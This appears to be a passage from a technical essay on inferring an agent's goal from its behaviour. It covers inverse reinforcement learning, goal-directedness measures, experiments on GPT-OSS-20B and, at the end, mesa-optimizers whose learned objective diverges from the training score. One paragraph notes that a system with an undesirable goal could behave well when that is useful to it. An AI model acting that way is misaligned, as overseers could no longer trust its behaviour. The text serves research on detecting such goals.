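Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and call the discounted reward that a policy collects from a state onwards the value of that state. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, no other action leads to states with a higher average value than the policy's action does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives this condition in a few lines. The reward of the current state drops out of the comparison because it is the same whatever the agent does next.

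Take three rooms in a row and an agent that can move left or right. Moving against an end wall leaves it where it is. The agent always moves right, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the rooms are worth a, b and c points per step from left to right, the condition comes down to

b ≤ c and a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c

"Always right" is optimal if the right-hand room is worth one point and the other rooms nothing. It is also optimal if the left, middle and right rooms are worth 5, 2 and 10 points. Zero points everywhere works too, because every policy is then optimal, and Martin lists this among the problems of the method in his lecture notes. If we draw the three values at random between 0 and 1, "always right" is optimal for 32% of the resulting tables.

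Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and experiments can remove the rest, a distinction by Amin and Singh that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Adding a constant to every reward, rescaling the rewards and applying potential-based shaping all leave the agent's preferences unchanged. To resolve the remaining ambiguity, an experimenter could lock the right-hand room to see which of the other two the agent prefers. Watching optimal behaviour under all possible transitions would settle every such question.

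### Any reward fits if the planner is unknown

The experiments work only if the agent is optimal, and people are not. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split an agent into a reward function and a planner, and allow any planner, however bad. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives.

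They then construct three pairs that fit any policy at all. For the thermostat that runs when the room is cold and stays off when it is warm, the pairs are:

- A planner that outputs "run when cold, off when warm" for every reward function, with a reward of zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of one point for running when cold or staying off when warm.
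- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of minus one point for the same actions.

These pairs look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the shortest description is not enough to rule them out. A pair that fits a policy can't have a much shorter description than the policy itself, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. Each contrived pair consists of the policy plus a short fixed routine, so all three are within a constant of the shortest possible length, provided that the description language can express a few basic operations briefly.

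An observer can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite either. If a planner and a reward function produce a policy, then reversing the sign of the reward and adding a second reversal inside the planner produces the same policy, and the description is only a few symbols longer. By this measure, the explanation that a person wants to be healthy and plans fairly well is about as simple as the explanation that they want to be ill and plan very badly.

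The true pair for a human is probably longer than the contrived ones because, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, it must specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it concerns people rather than simpler agents. The results about the contrived pairs and the reversed sign don't depend on it.

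The observer therefore has to assume something about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Assuming competence rules out the anti-greedy thermostat, which does as badly as possible by its own reward. But that isn't enough, because every policy is optimal both for a reward that is always zero and for a reward for doing exactly what that policy does.

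When behaviour is nearly constant, a reward that merely copies it is also short. The reward that copies a random table for a million rooms takes a million bits, which makes it easy to recognise as a copy, but the reward that copies "always press button 1" is just "one point for pressing button 1". Some short reward therefore fits any constant policy, and an observer who finds one has discovered nothing about the agent. "One point for leaving the controls alone" fits 99.9% of the plant operator's decisions but contains none of the fifty emergency clauses. "One point for holding 62.5% in the risky asset" fits Merton's investor perfectly but omits everything she plans to spend money on.

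We could rule out such copies by allowing only rewards that depend on the state alone. If we also exclude rewards that are the same everywhere, a short fit is no longer guaranteed. Under the uniform prior of Harwood and colleagues, with 1,000 states and 4 actions, any given reward of this kind makes "always press button 1" optimal in one environment out of 2²⁰⁰⁰. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ rewards have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so the chance that any of them fits is below 2⁻¹⁹⁰⁰. In the row of three rooms, by contrast, the short reward "one point in the right-hand room" fits. How much an observer can learn from a short fit therefore depends on how easy it is to find one in that environment.

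### Information about the goal

So far the question has been whether behaviour picks out one goal from all conceivable ones. It becomes easier if the observer has a list of candidates. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, consider an agent that may have any of several goals, one per run, and measure how strongly its action depends on the one it has:

I(G;A|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,G)

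G is the goal, and H(A|S,G) is the observer's uncertainty about the next action given both the state and the goal. Because mutual information is symmetric, a single action gives the observer as many bits about the goal as the agent uses to choose that action. This quantity differs from policy information, I(S;A|G), which we can calculate for each goal separately and then average.

Van Dijk and colleagues use the example of a grid world of six connected rooms, in which the agent moves north, east, south or west. Every empty cell inside the rooms is equally likely to be the goal, and the agent gets one point for reaching it, with a discount factor of 0.9. They computed a trade-off curve like the one for policy information, but for goal information. An agent with about half the goal information that optimal behaviour needs achieved close to 90% of the best performance.

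An agent needs a lot of information about the goal in central cells, where the goal may lie in any direction, and little in remote cells, where almost every goal lies in the same direction. The need peaks at the crossing points between doorways, sometimes several cells before the door. Policies that used more information about the goal generally also used more about the state, though the balance depended on which of the two was penalised more heavily.

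An agent that economises on goal information ends up concealing its goal. If going north is right for every goal and going east is right for only some, it goes north and needs no information about the goal at all. An observer who watches it cross a room learns little until it reaches a crossing point, where its next move rules out every cell in the room it turned away from. The reward contains nothing in favour of secrecy. The same habit keeps the agent's options open, so that if its goal changed on the way, its earlier steps would more often turn out to have been right. (A complete run still gives the goal away, because the agent ends up there.)

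Goal information and policy information can vary independently. The table, calculated from the definitions, covers agents with two equally likely goals. The thermostats are in rooms that are cold half the time.

| Behaviour under the two goals | Policy information, I(S;A\|G) | Goal information, I(G;A\|S) |
|---|---|---|
| Always left for one goal, always right for the other | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always left for both | 0 bits | 0 bits |
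| Run when cold for both | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Run when cold for one goal, run when warm for the other | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the top row, the agents use no information about their surroundings, yet an observer can identify the goal from a single step. In the bottom row, an observer who pooled the records of both thermostats without knowing their goals would find the heater on half the time when the room is cold and half the time when it is warm. Their estimate of I(S;A) would be zero, although each thermostat responds perfectly to the temperature.

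### One choice among m actions

The step to the left or right is worth 1 bit, and watching longer doesn't add to it. Suppose an observer already knows that an agent takes the same action in every state, and records T decisions to find out which goal it has. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the record provides into one term per decision:

I(G; A₁, ..., A_T) = I(G;A₁) + I(G;A₂|A₁) + ... + I(G;A_T|A₁, ..., A_(T−1))

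Every term after the first is zero, because the first action determines all the others. The first term can't exceed H(A₁), which is at most log₂ m for an agent with m actions. Recording the states adds no information about the goal if the goal affects them only through the agent's actions. So an observer who knows that behaviour is constant can learn at most log₂ m further bits about the goal, however many decisions they observe.

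The three rooms illustrate the limit. If we again draw their values at random, "always right" is optimal for 32% of the tables, "always left" for another 32%, and the remaining 37% call for a policy that varies with the room. Learning that the agent's behaviour is constant gives the observer 0.66 bits about the table. Learning that the constant is "right" gives exactly 1 bit more, which is log₂ 2. (The constancy itself can be worth much more in other environments, and whether it says anything about how simple the goal is needs separate treatment.)

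Having more actions to choose from raises the limit on what one choice can reveal, but only slowly. If Merton's investor picks her share of the risky asset in steps of half a percentage point, she has 201 options, and her choice can give an observer at most 7.7 bits. If she picks 62.5%, an observer who knows the market figures can work out that her risk aversion is 2, which is part of her objective. But watching her make the same choice for fifty years would reveal none of her 600 monthly weights.

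The limit does not hold when an agent's usual behaviour has exceptions. In the first emergency, an observer sees the plant operator follow one of the fifty procedures, so almost everything an observer can learn about the clauses comes from one decision in a thousand. The limit also does not apply to an agent that chooses its actions at random, with the same probabilities in every state, because a longer record gives a more precise estimate of those probabilities, which may depend on the goal.

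### Does the behaviour call for a goal at all?

The calculations above assume that the agent has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and held that this is justified where it helps to predict what the system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimises. They give devices and agents equal prior probability, then apply Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour.

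A falling stone counts as a device rather than an agent, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that AlphaGo uses to choose moves plays Go at a high level even without search. Orseau and colleagues think it invites description as an agent, since "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set point" and "keep the temperature near the set point" are about equally simple.

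Their test environment is a grid with four coloured balloons and a triangle that moves around it. A device picks its move from the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. An agent heads for one of the balloons with some error rate. Suppose the triangle moves up ten times through empty cells, always with the same last move. Their formulas then give these probabilities:

| Position of the balloons | Probability that the triangle is an agent |
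|---|---|
| One straight ahead, three directly behind | 87% |
| One diagonally ahead, three directly behind | 0.7% |
| All four directly behind | 0.04% |

The behaviour is the same in each row. With a balloon diagonally ahead, moving right would have been just as good at every step, so the goal predicts the ten upward moves poorly. The 87% is also partly due to how the two descriptions handle mistakes. The agent description has a single error rate, while the device description has a separate probability for each of the three wrong moves, which spreads its predictions more thinly. If we give the device description a single error rate too, the result is exactly 50% however many steps we observe, so constant movement towards a goal is equally good evidence for a device and for an agent.

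MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a particular goal predicts behaviour. The goal is given as a utility function, which plays the role of a reward function here. For each attainable score, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which gives a set of policies covering every level of competence. They then find the policy in this set that best predicts the agent's actions, and measure how much better it predicts them than a uniform guess does. The result ranges from zero to log₂ m bits per decision, where m is the number of available actions.

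For a single decision, the policies in the set have the same form as those on the trade-off curve, except that they start from an even mix of actions instead of the agent's habitual one. A constant policy has no policy information, but it is as far as possible from an even mix. In a room that is cold half the time, a thermostat that always runs scores zero for the goal of a comfortable room, but 1 bit per decision, the maximum, for the goal of burning as much fuel as possible. A thermostat that decides by coin toss scores zero for both goals, so this measure, unlike policy information, distinguishes fixed behaviour from random behaviour.

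However, the measure has the same ambiguities as reward functions. If the candidate goals include "one point for the usual action", every deterministic policy gets the full log₂ m bits. The set also contains a policy for the lowest attainable score, so a policy gets the same value for a goal and for its opposite, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's result. MacDermott and colleagues also define a version for goals about chosen variables, such as the temperature of the room. This version excludes rewards for particular button presses, although "make the room as hot as possible" still predicts the thermostat that always runs.

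Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a definition of goal-directedness under which constant policies score close to zero. For a given goal and set of assumptions about the world, consider the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent, counting both the length of its description and the computation it needs. The agent's score is the complexity of that policy minus the complexity of the goal and assumptions, for whichever goal and assumptions make this difference largest. Copying the policy into the reward doesn't raise the score, because the reward is then as complex as the policy. A strong chess player scores highly because the goal is short and every equally good policy needs a great deal of storage or computation.

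Kosoy's definition scores how much a policy does to achieve its goal. The score can't exceed the amount of information needed to specify the policy, so an agent that always takes the same action scores close to zero, whatever its goal. This is true of the warehouse robot that stands still, even though its objective includes a catalogue of thousands of objects.

A constant action can still have a large effect. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, judges a regulator by how much shorter the description of the world's output is with the regulator on than with it switched off. In the earlier example, a lever returns a 16-position dial to zero. If someone turns the dial at random 1,000 times, recording its positions takes about 4,000 bits. If an agent pulls the lever after each turn, the record is a row of zeros. The gap is nearly 4,000 bits, although the agent's policy information is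 zero. An agent that always outputs zero is identical to Ruffini's switched-off regulator, so its gap is zero even if the world's output is simple.

Ruffini argues that a large gap makes it unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information. The lever-puller doesn't fit this well, since its program is a dozen bits long and it can't share much more than a dozen bits with anything. Ruffini also shows that a good regulator acts as if it were minimising the description length of the output, though it need not compute anything of the kind. This doesn't help an observer identify the agent's goal, because the same description applies whether the agent brings the dial to zero or to seven.

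### Is goal-directedness an objective property?

The same constant behaviour can score anywhere from zero to the maximum for goal-directedness, depending on the measure and the candidate goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and that such scores describe how well a formal model fits a system.

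The running example is a mouse in a maze that may contain cheese. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, and an observer can't distinguish wandering at random from pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues give a goal-directedness score of zero for goals that the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally directed at the cheese. If every route leads to a black hole, the result depends on whether the model represents the routes as different outcomes.

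Even with cheese in the maze, the mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Every extra condition defines a new goal, and always running straight to the cheese is consistent with all of them. Other agents make the goal even harder to infer. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, so an observer has to model what each mouse believes about the other.

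Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the system doesn't avoid these problems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about other methods because the classifiers were given only raw weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' design may explain the result.

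A measurement can be useful even if it depends on a framework. Policy information depends on the choice of state variable, and description length on the choice of language, but both are definite once those choices are made. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be practical tools if their users state the assumptions. They recommend watching agents in simulations under varying conditions. An observer can also use this method to tell apart goals that lead to the same constant behaviour in one environment.

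Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They had the model navigate to a goal square in grids of various sizes and compared its moves with the optimal ones. They also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal. An agent that always moves right could score perfectly in a corridor with the goal at the right end but would fail completely in the mirror image. GPT-OSS-20B's performance did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the original and altered grids.

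The model's moves became less accurate in larger grids and those with more walls. This could reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal, so Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations. From these they could decode a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map.

In one variant, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected it 67% of the time. From the moves alone, an observer can't tell whether the key had some value for the model or whether the model had misread the task.

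## When is low policy information evidence of a simple goal?

If an agent is competent, low policy information rules out every goal that needs more bits than the agent uses. Among the remaining goals, low policy information may favour simple ones, elaborate ones or neither, depending on the environment.

### Goals that need more bits than the agent uses

For any goal g, the trade-off curve gives the fewest bits per decision that will reach an expected reward of V. Call that number I_g(V). An agent that uses fewer bits can't reach V:

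if I(S;A) < I_g(V), the agent's expected reward under g is below V

Suppose an observer measures 0.3 bits of policy information for a thermostat in a room that is cold half the time. A thermostat with 0.3 bits can be right in at most 81% of minutes. The observer can therefore rule out a thermostat that keeps the room comfortable with 90% accuracy, because that takes 0.53 bits.

This argument does not depend on the length of g. Suppose an agent uses 0.1 bits per decision. If it is playing the take-away game with k = 3 and all heap sizes equally frequent, it can't be a perfect player, because perfect play needs 1.19 bits. The measurement therefore rules out competent pursuit of a very short objective, "take the last chip". If the agent is running the chemical plant, 0.1 bits is more than enough to follow all fifty emergency clauses perfectly, although they take 100,000 bits to write down.

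High policy information doesn't rule out goals in this way, because an agent can always use more bits than its goal requires. But an agent with low policy information may be pursuing its goal incompetently. For example, a beginner who really wants to take the last chip may take one chip every time.

Comparing the two numbers is valid only if both are calculated for the same state variable and state distribution, in the actual environment.

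The observer has to record whatever the agent responds to. Anyone who logs the day of the week instead of the temperature will measure close to zero bits for a perfect thermostat and wrongly conclude that it isn't keeping the room comfortable. Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economic models usually assume the observer sees only part of what the decision maker sees. A choice that follows a fixed rule then looks partly random to the observer. Leaving out part of the state can lower the measured policy information but never raise it, so the resulting error is always to rule out too many goals.

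The state frequencies have to match too. The 1.19-bit figure doesn't apply to the game that starts at 20 against an opponent who always takes one chip, where zero bits are enough. If the agent's choices affect which states it meets, as with the driver who picks the straight road, the minimum has to cover all policies, each with the state frequencies it produces.

Finally, I_g(V) depends on what each action does. Setting the 16-position dial to zero takes 4 bits if the agent turns the dial and none if it pulls the lever, so an observer who doesn't know about the lever would rule out the right goal. The observer can't work out what each action does from the agent's behaviour alone. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that it is impossible in principle to infer both a goal and a world model from behaviour without further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of the two.

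Both numbers must also come from the same measure. Archer and colleagues list one that uses an even mix of actions as its baseline. By that measure, an agent that always goes north when it could go in any of four directions uses 2 bits per decision instead of zero.

### The odds when the environment is unknown

Many goals usually survive this test, both simple and elaborate. To find out whether low policy information favours the simple ones, we can compare how likely it is under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives

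odds after = odds before × P(low information | simple goal) / P(low information | elaborate goal)

where the odds are those of a simple goal against an elaborate one. If the ratio is 10, an observer who began with even odds ends up 91% confident that the goal is simple. If it is 1, the observation changes nothing.

The ratio is exactly 1 in the setting that Harwood and colleagues study. They don't discuss simple and elaborate goals, but the result follows from their theorem in a few steps. We assume that the agent is optimal for some non-constant reward over states. We also assume that the observer doesn't know the environment and has a prior that doesn't depend on the goal and stays the same when we relabel the actions separately in each state.

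1. For any one such reward, each of the mⁿ deterministic policies is optimal with probability 1/mⁿ. This is what the swapping argument established.
2. There are m constant policies, one for each action, so the probability that the optimal policy is constant is m/mⁿ.
3. The reward does not appear in m/mⁿ. The average over any collection of simple goals is therefore m/mⁿ, and so is the average over any collection of elaborate ones.

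With three states and two actions, a constant policy is optimal with probability 2/8, whether the reward marks a single state or is a table of random numbers. With 1,000 states and four actions, the probability is 2⁻¹⁹⁹⁸. Seeing a constant policy there would be very surprising, but equally so under both hypotheses, so it wouldn't be evidence for either.

The same reasoning applies to policies that press one button in all but ten states. It also applies to low policy information when every state has equal weight, because both properties depend only on which action the policy takes in each state. If we instead weight states by how often the agent visits them, the ratio can move slightly away from 1, because different rewards lead the agent to different states.

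A ratio of 1 is easily changed, because constant policies are so rare under this prior that any other source of them would produce most of them. For example, a reward of one point for each press of button 1 depends only on actions, so a constant policy is optimal in every environment. Suppose that one simple goal in a million is of this type, and one elaborate goal in a billion is the same kind of reward with irrelevant detail added. With 1,000 states, practically every constant policy then comes from such a goal, and the ratio rises to 1,000. This new ratio simply reflects the observer's guess about how common such goals are.

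The independence assumption can also fail, because people usually design an environment and a score together. A factory, for example, may lay out its floor so that a robot's task needs only one movement. Consistent wiring throughout a building would also break the prior's symmetry.

### The odds in a known environment

Once the observer knows what the actions do, the ratio can take almost any value. A small model shows what it depends on. Suppose that there are eight equally frequent states and two actions, and that the number of points by which action 1 beats action 2 in state s is

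b + u(s)

The number b is an advantage that action 1 has under every goal. For example, action 1 might leave a machine that is needed for most goals running, and action 2 might switch it off. The number u(s) depends on the goal and lies between −1 and 1. An elaborate goal has a separate uniform random draw from this range for each of the eight states, while a simple goal has one draw that all eight states share. The agent is optimal, so it takes action 1 wherever b + u(s) is positive and action 2 wherever it is negative.

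Under a simple goal, the sum is the same in every state, so the policy is constant with probability 1.

Under an elaborate goal, a given state calls for action 1 if its draw is above −b. For b between 0 and 1, the range from −b to 1 has length 1 + b, out of a total length of 2, so this happens with probability (1 + b)/2. The policy is constant if all eight states call for action 1 or all eight call for action 2:

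P(constant | elaborate) = ((1 + b)/2)⁸ + ((1 − b)/2)⁸

At b = 0.5, this is 0.75⁸ + 0.25⁸ ≈ 0.100, and the ratio is 1/0.100 ≈ 10. When b ≥ 1, no draw can outweigh the advantage of action 1, so every goal leads to the same constant policy and the ratio is 1.

These simple goals always produce constant behaviour, so the model assumes much of its answer. Winning a board game is also a simple goal, but it calls for different actions in different states. Suppose instead that 95% of simple goals give two points for action 2 in even-numbered states and two points for action 1 in odd-numbered ones. This rule takes one line to write down and outweighs any b below 2, so the optimal policy takes action 2 in half of the states and action 1 in the other half. Only the other 5% of simple goals, with their single shared draw, now lead to a constant policy. The ratio therefore falls to a twentieth of its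 former value, which at b = 0.9 is 0.05/0.663 ≈ 0.075.

| Advantage of action 1 (b) | Constant policies among elaborate goals | Ratio if all simple goals share one draw | Ratio if 95% of simple goals need both actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 128 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 66.3% | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.05 |

With a ratio of 0.075, an observer who starts from even odds and sees a constant policy should put the chance of a simple goal at about 7%. At b = 0.9, the details of an elaborate goal seldom change the best action, while most simple goals require strict alternation. Under the 95% assumption, a constant policy is evidence for a simple goal only if b is below about 0.375.

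The 95% is an invented figure for the share of simple goals that call for varied behaviour in this environment. An observer would have to estimate that share before drawing any conclusion. People who take constant behaviour as a sign of a simple goal implicitly assume that the share is small and that no action has a large advantage under most goals.

In the corridor with the off switch, the ratio is 1. An agent with a single favourite among the 100 final states, each equally likely to be the favourite, walks the 999 steps in 99% of cases. So does an agent with a full table of random points. Nearly constant behaviour in that corridor therefore shows only that the agent probably doesn't most want to be switched off.

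More states can make the evidence much stronger. With 1,000 equally frequent states and b = 0.9, an elaborate goal produces a constant policy with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, so the ratio is about 2 × 10²² if all simple goals share one draw, and about 10²¹ in the 5% version. The evidence grows this way only when the separate draws each have some chance of changing the best action. At b = 1 they have no chance of changing it, so the ratio is 1 (or 0.05 in the 5% version) however many states there are.

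It also matters whether the observer sees a perfectly constant policy or only knows that policy information is low. A policy that departs from its usual action in one of the eight states has 0.54 bits. If that counts as low, the ratio under the shared-draw version of simple goals falls from 128 to 14 at b = 0, from 10 to 2.7 at b = 0.5, and from 1.5 to 1.06 at b = 0.9.

### States that hardly ever occur

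Now suppose that b is 0 and that one of the eight states accounts for 99.3% of decisions, while each of the other seven accounts for 0.1%. An elaborate goal still has eight separate draws and usually calls for both actions. Its policy information is highest when all seven rare states call for the opposite action to the common one, but that maximum is only 0.06 bits, so every goal in the model, simple or elaborate, stays at or below 0.06 bits. A measurement in that range therefore has a ratio of 1, compared with 128 when the states were equally frequent.

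An observer could look for perfect constancy instead of a low average, since the full table of actions is as informative as before. But the observer would have to see the agent in every rare state, and a record of 1,000 decisions has only about a 4% chance of including all seven.

Rare conditions also make it hard to predict what an agent will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that chooses the best action according to its own model of the world. An observer knows what the agent is maximising, and knows that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. Someone then changes the environment, and the observer tries to rule out some of the agent's possible decisions.

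In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that is affected by blood pressure. Blood pressure is good in 40% of patients. The system must then treat people who take a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. These people may respond differently from those whose blood pressure is naturally good, because an unrecorded factor, such as general fitness, may affect both blood pressure and the disease. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything the observer has recorded but lead to different treatments for the new patients.

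Their theorem says exactly when the observer can rule a decision out. Take the simplest version, where the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure and the system has no other information about the patient. To rule out treatment B in favour of treatment A, the observer needs

P(good pressure and success under A) + P(good pressure and failure under B) > 1

Neither term can exceed the share of patients with good blood pressure. If that share is one half or less, the sum can't exceed 1, and the observer can't rule out either treatment, however large the record. A condition that holds in one case out of a thousand is nowhere near enough. (An observer who knows that no hidden factor is at work can learn from rarer cases.)

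### Choosing environments that separate goals

Observers who can arrange the agent's surroundings don't have to wait for rare states. They can also avoid settings where the same action would serve different goals.

The three rooms are again in a row, and the right-hand room has a heater. Button 1 moves the agent right and button 2 moves it left. The agent always presses button 1, and the observer is considering three possible goals for it. The table shows which button each goal requires after a change to the building.

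| Change | Press button 1 | Be in the right-hand room | Be in the room with the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap the two buttons | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Move the heater to the left-hand room | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both changes at once | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The observer can identify the goal by swapping the buttons and moving the heater in separate trials. If the observer makes both changes at once and the agent still presses button 1, the agent may want to press that button or it may be following the heater.

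Policy information is zero in every row and for every goal, so the evidence comes from comparing the rows. If we count the wiring as part of the state and swap the buttons half the time, an agent that wants to be in the right-hand room uses 1 bit per decision. Zero bits in one building can therefore mean that the agent never had a reason to act differently there.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out the limits of this method. Their procedure needs only two actions, but they assume that the agent is optimal in every environment, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the experimenter sees the whole policy and can make any action lead to any state.

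1. Pair up the states, and let the agent choose in each pair between staying where it is and moving to the other state. Its choice shows which of the two is worth more. One environment can test all the pairs together, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a lottery that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Depending on the choice, raise or lower α for that state and repeat. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's value on a scale from worst to best.

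The number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1%, steps 1 and 2 take about ten environments each and step 3 takes seven, for a total of about 27.

In each environment in step 3, the agent chooses between two actions in each of 998 states, so its choices can provide up to 998 bits about the goal, compared with at most 1 bit if it is known to take the same action in every state. Environments are most informative when the agent's action depends on where it is, so an experimenter who wants to learn about a goal should look for conditions that raise policy information.

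Even this procedure can't rule out a reward that is the same in every state, so Amin and Singh claim to identify only rewards that vary between states.

They consider such complete control of an environment unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to square X. It may care only about X, or it may also get a smaller reward from square Y and pass through Y when that adds no steps. A second maze shows that Y has value for the agent. In a third maze, the agent goes to Y instead of X when X is at least 11 steps away and Y is at most 4, which shows how the two rewards compare.

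They tested this on simulated 10 × 10 mazes, where one square was worth 10 points, five squares were worth 1 point and the rest nothing. Even after they tried many mazes and settings, the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 points on at least one square. Their alternative picks each new maze to shrink the set of rewards that fit the observations as much as possible, whatever the agent does in it. They prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan. Until then, most research had used one fixed environment, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up that aims to predict what the agent would want in new tasks.

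Observing the agent in several environments doesn't always multiply the evidence. Suppose the agent in the eight-state model takes the same action in every state at b = 0.9, where the ratio is 1.5, and again after the experimenter reduces b to 0.5, where the ratio is 10. The combined ratio is about 10, not 15, because the draws are the same in both tests, and any draws that make action 1 best in every state at 0.5 also do so at 0.9. The first test therefore adds no evidence to the second. Reducing b to 0 would raise the ratio to 128 if the behaviour stayed constant.

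Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet the conditions in Amin and Singh's theorem, which include optimal choices and perfect generalisation to new environments, but they still changed one feature at a time. In the test with two equally short routes, they ran GPT-OSS-20B on pairs of grids that were identical except for a useless key. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, and its routes in the two versions often differed. Any difference beyond the model's own randomness must be due to the key. But Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with an undesirable goal could behave well when that is useful to it.

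### Tests for costly attention

An agent may also behave uniformly because finding out more isn't worth it. Economists have tests for this explanation. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) ask which patterns of apparent mistakes could come from someone who weighs the cost of information against its benefits, without assuming a particular formula for the cost.

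Their test has two parts. One checks that the agent makes good use of whatever information it has, meaning that it couldn't gain by replacing one action with another every time it takes that action. A thermostat that is right 75% of the time passes. When it turns the heater on, the room is cold three times out of four, so leaving the heater off every time instead would lose points. A thermostat that is wrong 75% of the time fails, since it would gain by doing the opposite.

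The other part compares decisions with different stakes. Suppose a right choice is worth 1 point on some days and 4 points on others, and the agent is right 90% of the time on low-stakes days and 75% on high-stakes days. Over one day of each kind, it earns an average of 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 points. If it had swapped its levels of attention, it would have earned 0.75 + 3.6 = 4.35 points with the same total effort. So the agent can't be maximizing points minus the effort of gathering information, however that effort is measured.

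Changing the stakes can also distinguish the two thermostats that behaved identically, one with a loose wire and the other with a charge of 0.63 points per bit. Both are right in 75% of minutes when a right choice is worth 1 point. If a right choice is worth 4 points and the charge stays the same, the trade-off formula predicts that the thermostat with the charge will be right in 98.8% of minutes, while the one with the loose wire will still be right in 75%. The rise in accuracy distinguishes them, since both would pass Caplin and Dean's test. A rise like this shows that the earlier low policy information was due to the charge for information and had little to do with the length of the goal.

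To change the stakes, the experimenter has to know what the agent values, but when the goal is unknown, this is what they are trying to find out. Some researchers therefore estimate the agent's values and information costs together. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) first tests whether behaviour is consistent with costly attention, then estimates these values and costs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for some pair of values and costs to explain an agent's choices.

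Constant behaviour easily satisfies such conditions. If an agent takes the same action under all the stakes the experimenter tries, its behaviour fits any goal for which that action is best on average, provided the penalty on information is large enough. In the eight-state model, this includes every elaborate goal whose eight draws have a positive average after b is added to each, even if several of them call for action 2.

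## Does training that favours simple policies also favour simple goals?

Behaviour can only shift the odds between a simple goal and an elaborate one, so an observer also needs odds to start from. Some people who work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, derive these starting odds from the way neural networks learn. Their argument has three steps:

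1. Training tends to produce networks that compute simple functions.
2. A trained agent's goal is part of what its network has learned.
3. Training therefore tends to produce simple goals.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) address an early version of this question. They consider a trained network that itself searches for actions that score well on an internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the score used in training.

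Suppose a network trains on a single long maze. It could store every turn, or it could store a general method for solving mazes, which has a shorter description. If training favours short descriptions, it may find the general method even though the network sees only one maze. The same preference would also affect which objective the network learns. If every door in the training mazes is red, "reach something red" earns the same score as "reach a door". Far more objectives match the intended one on the training mazes than match it everywhere, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that some of the unintended ones will usually have shorter descriptions than the intended one.

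### What the measurements of simplicity cover

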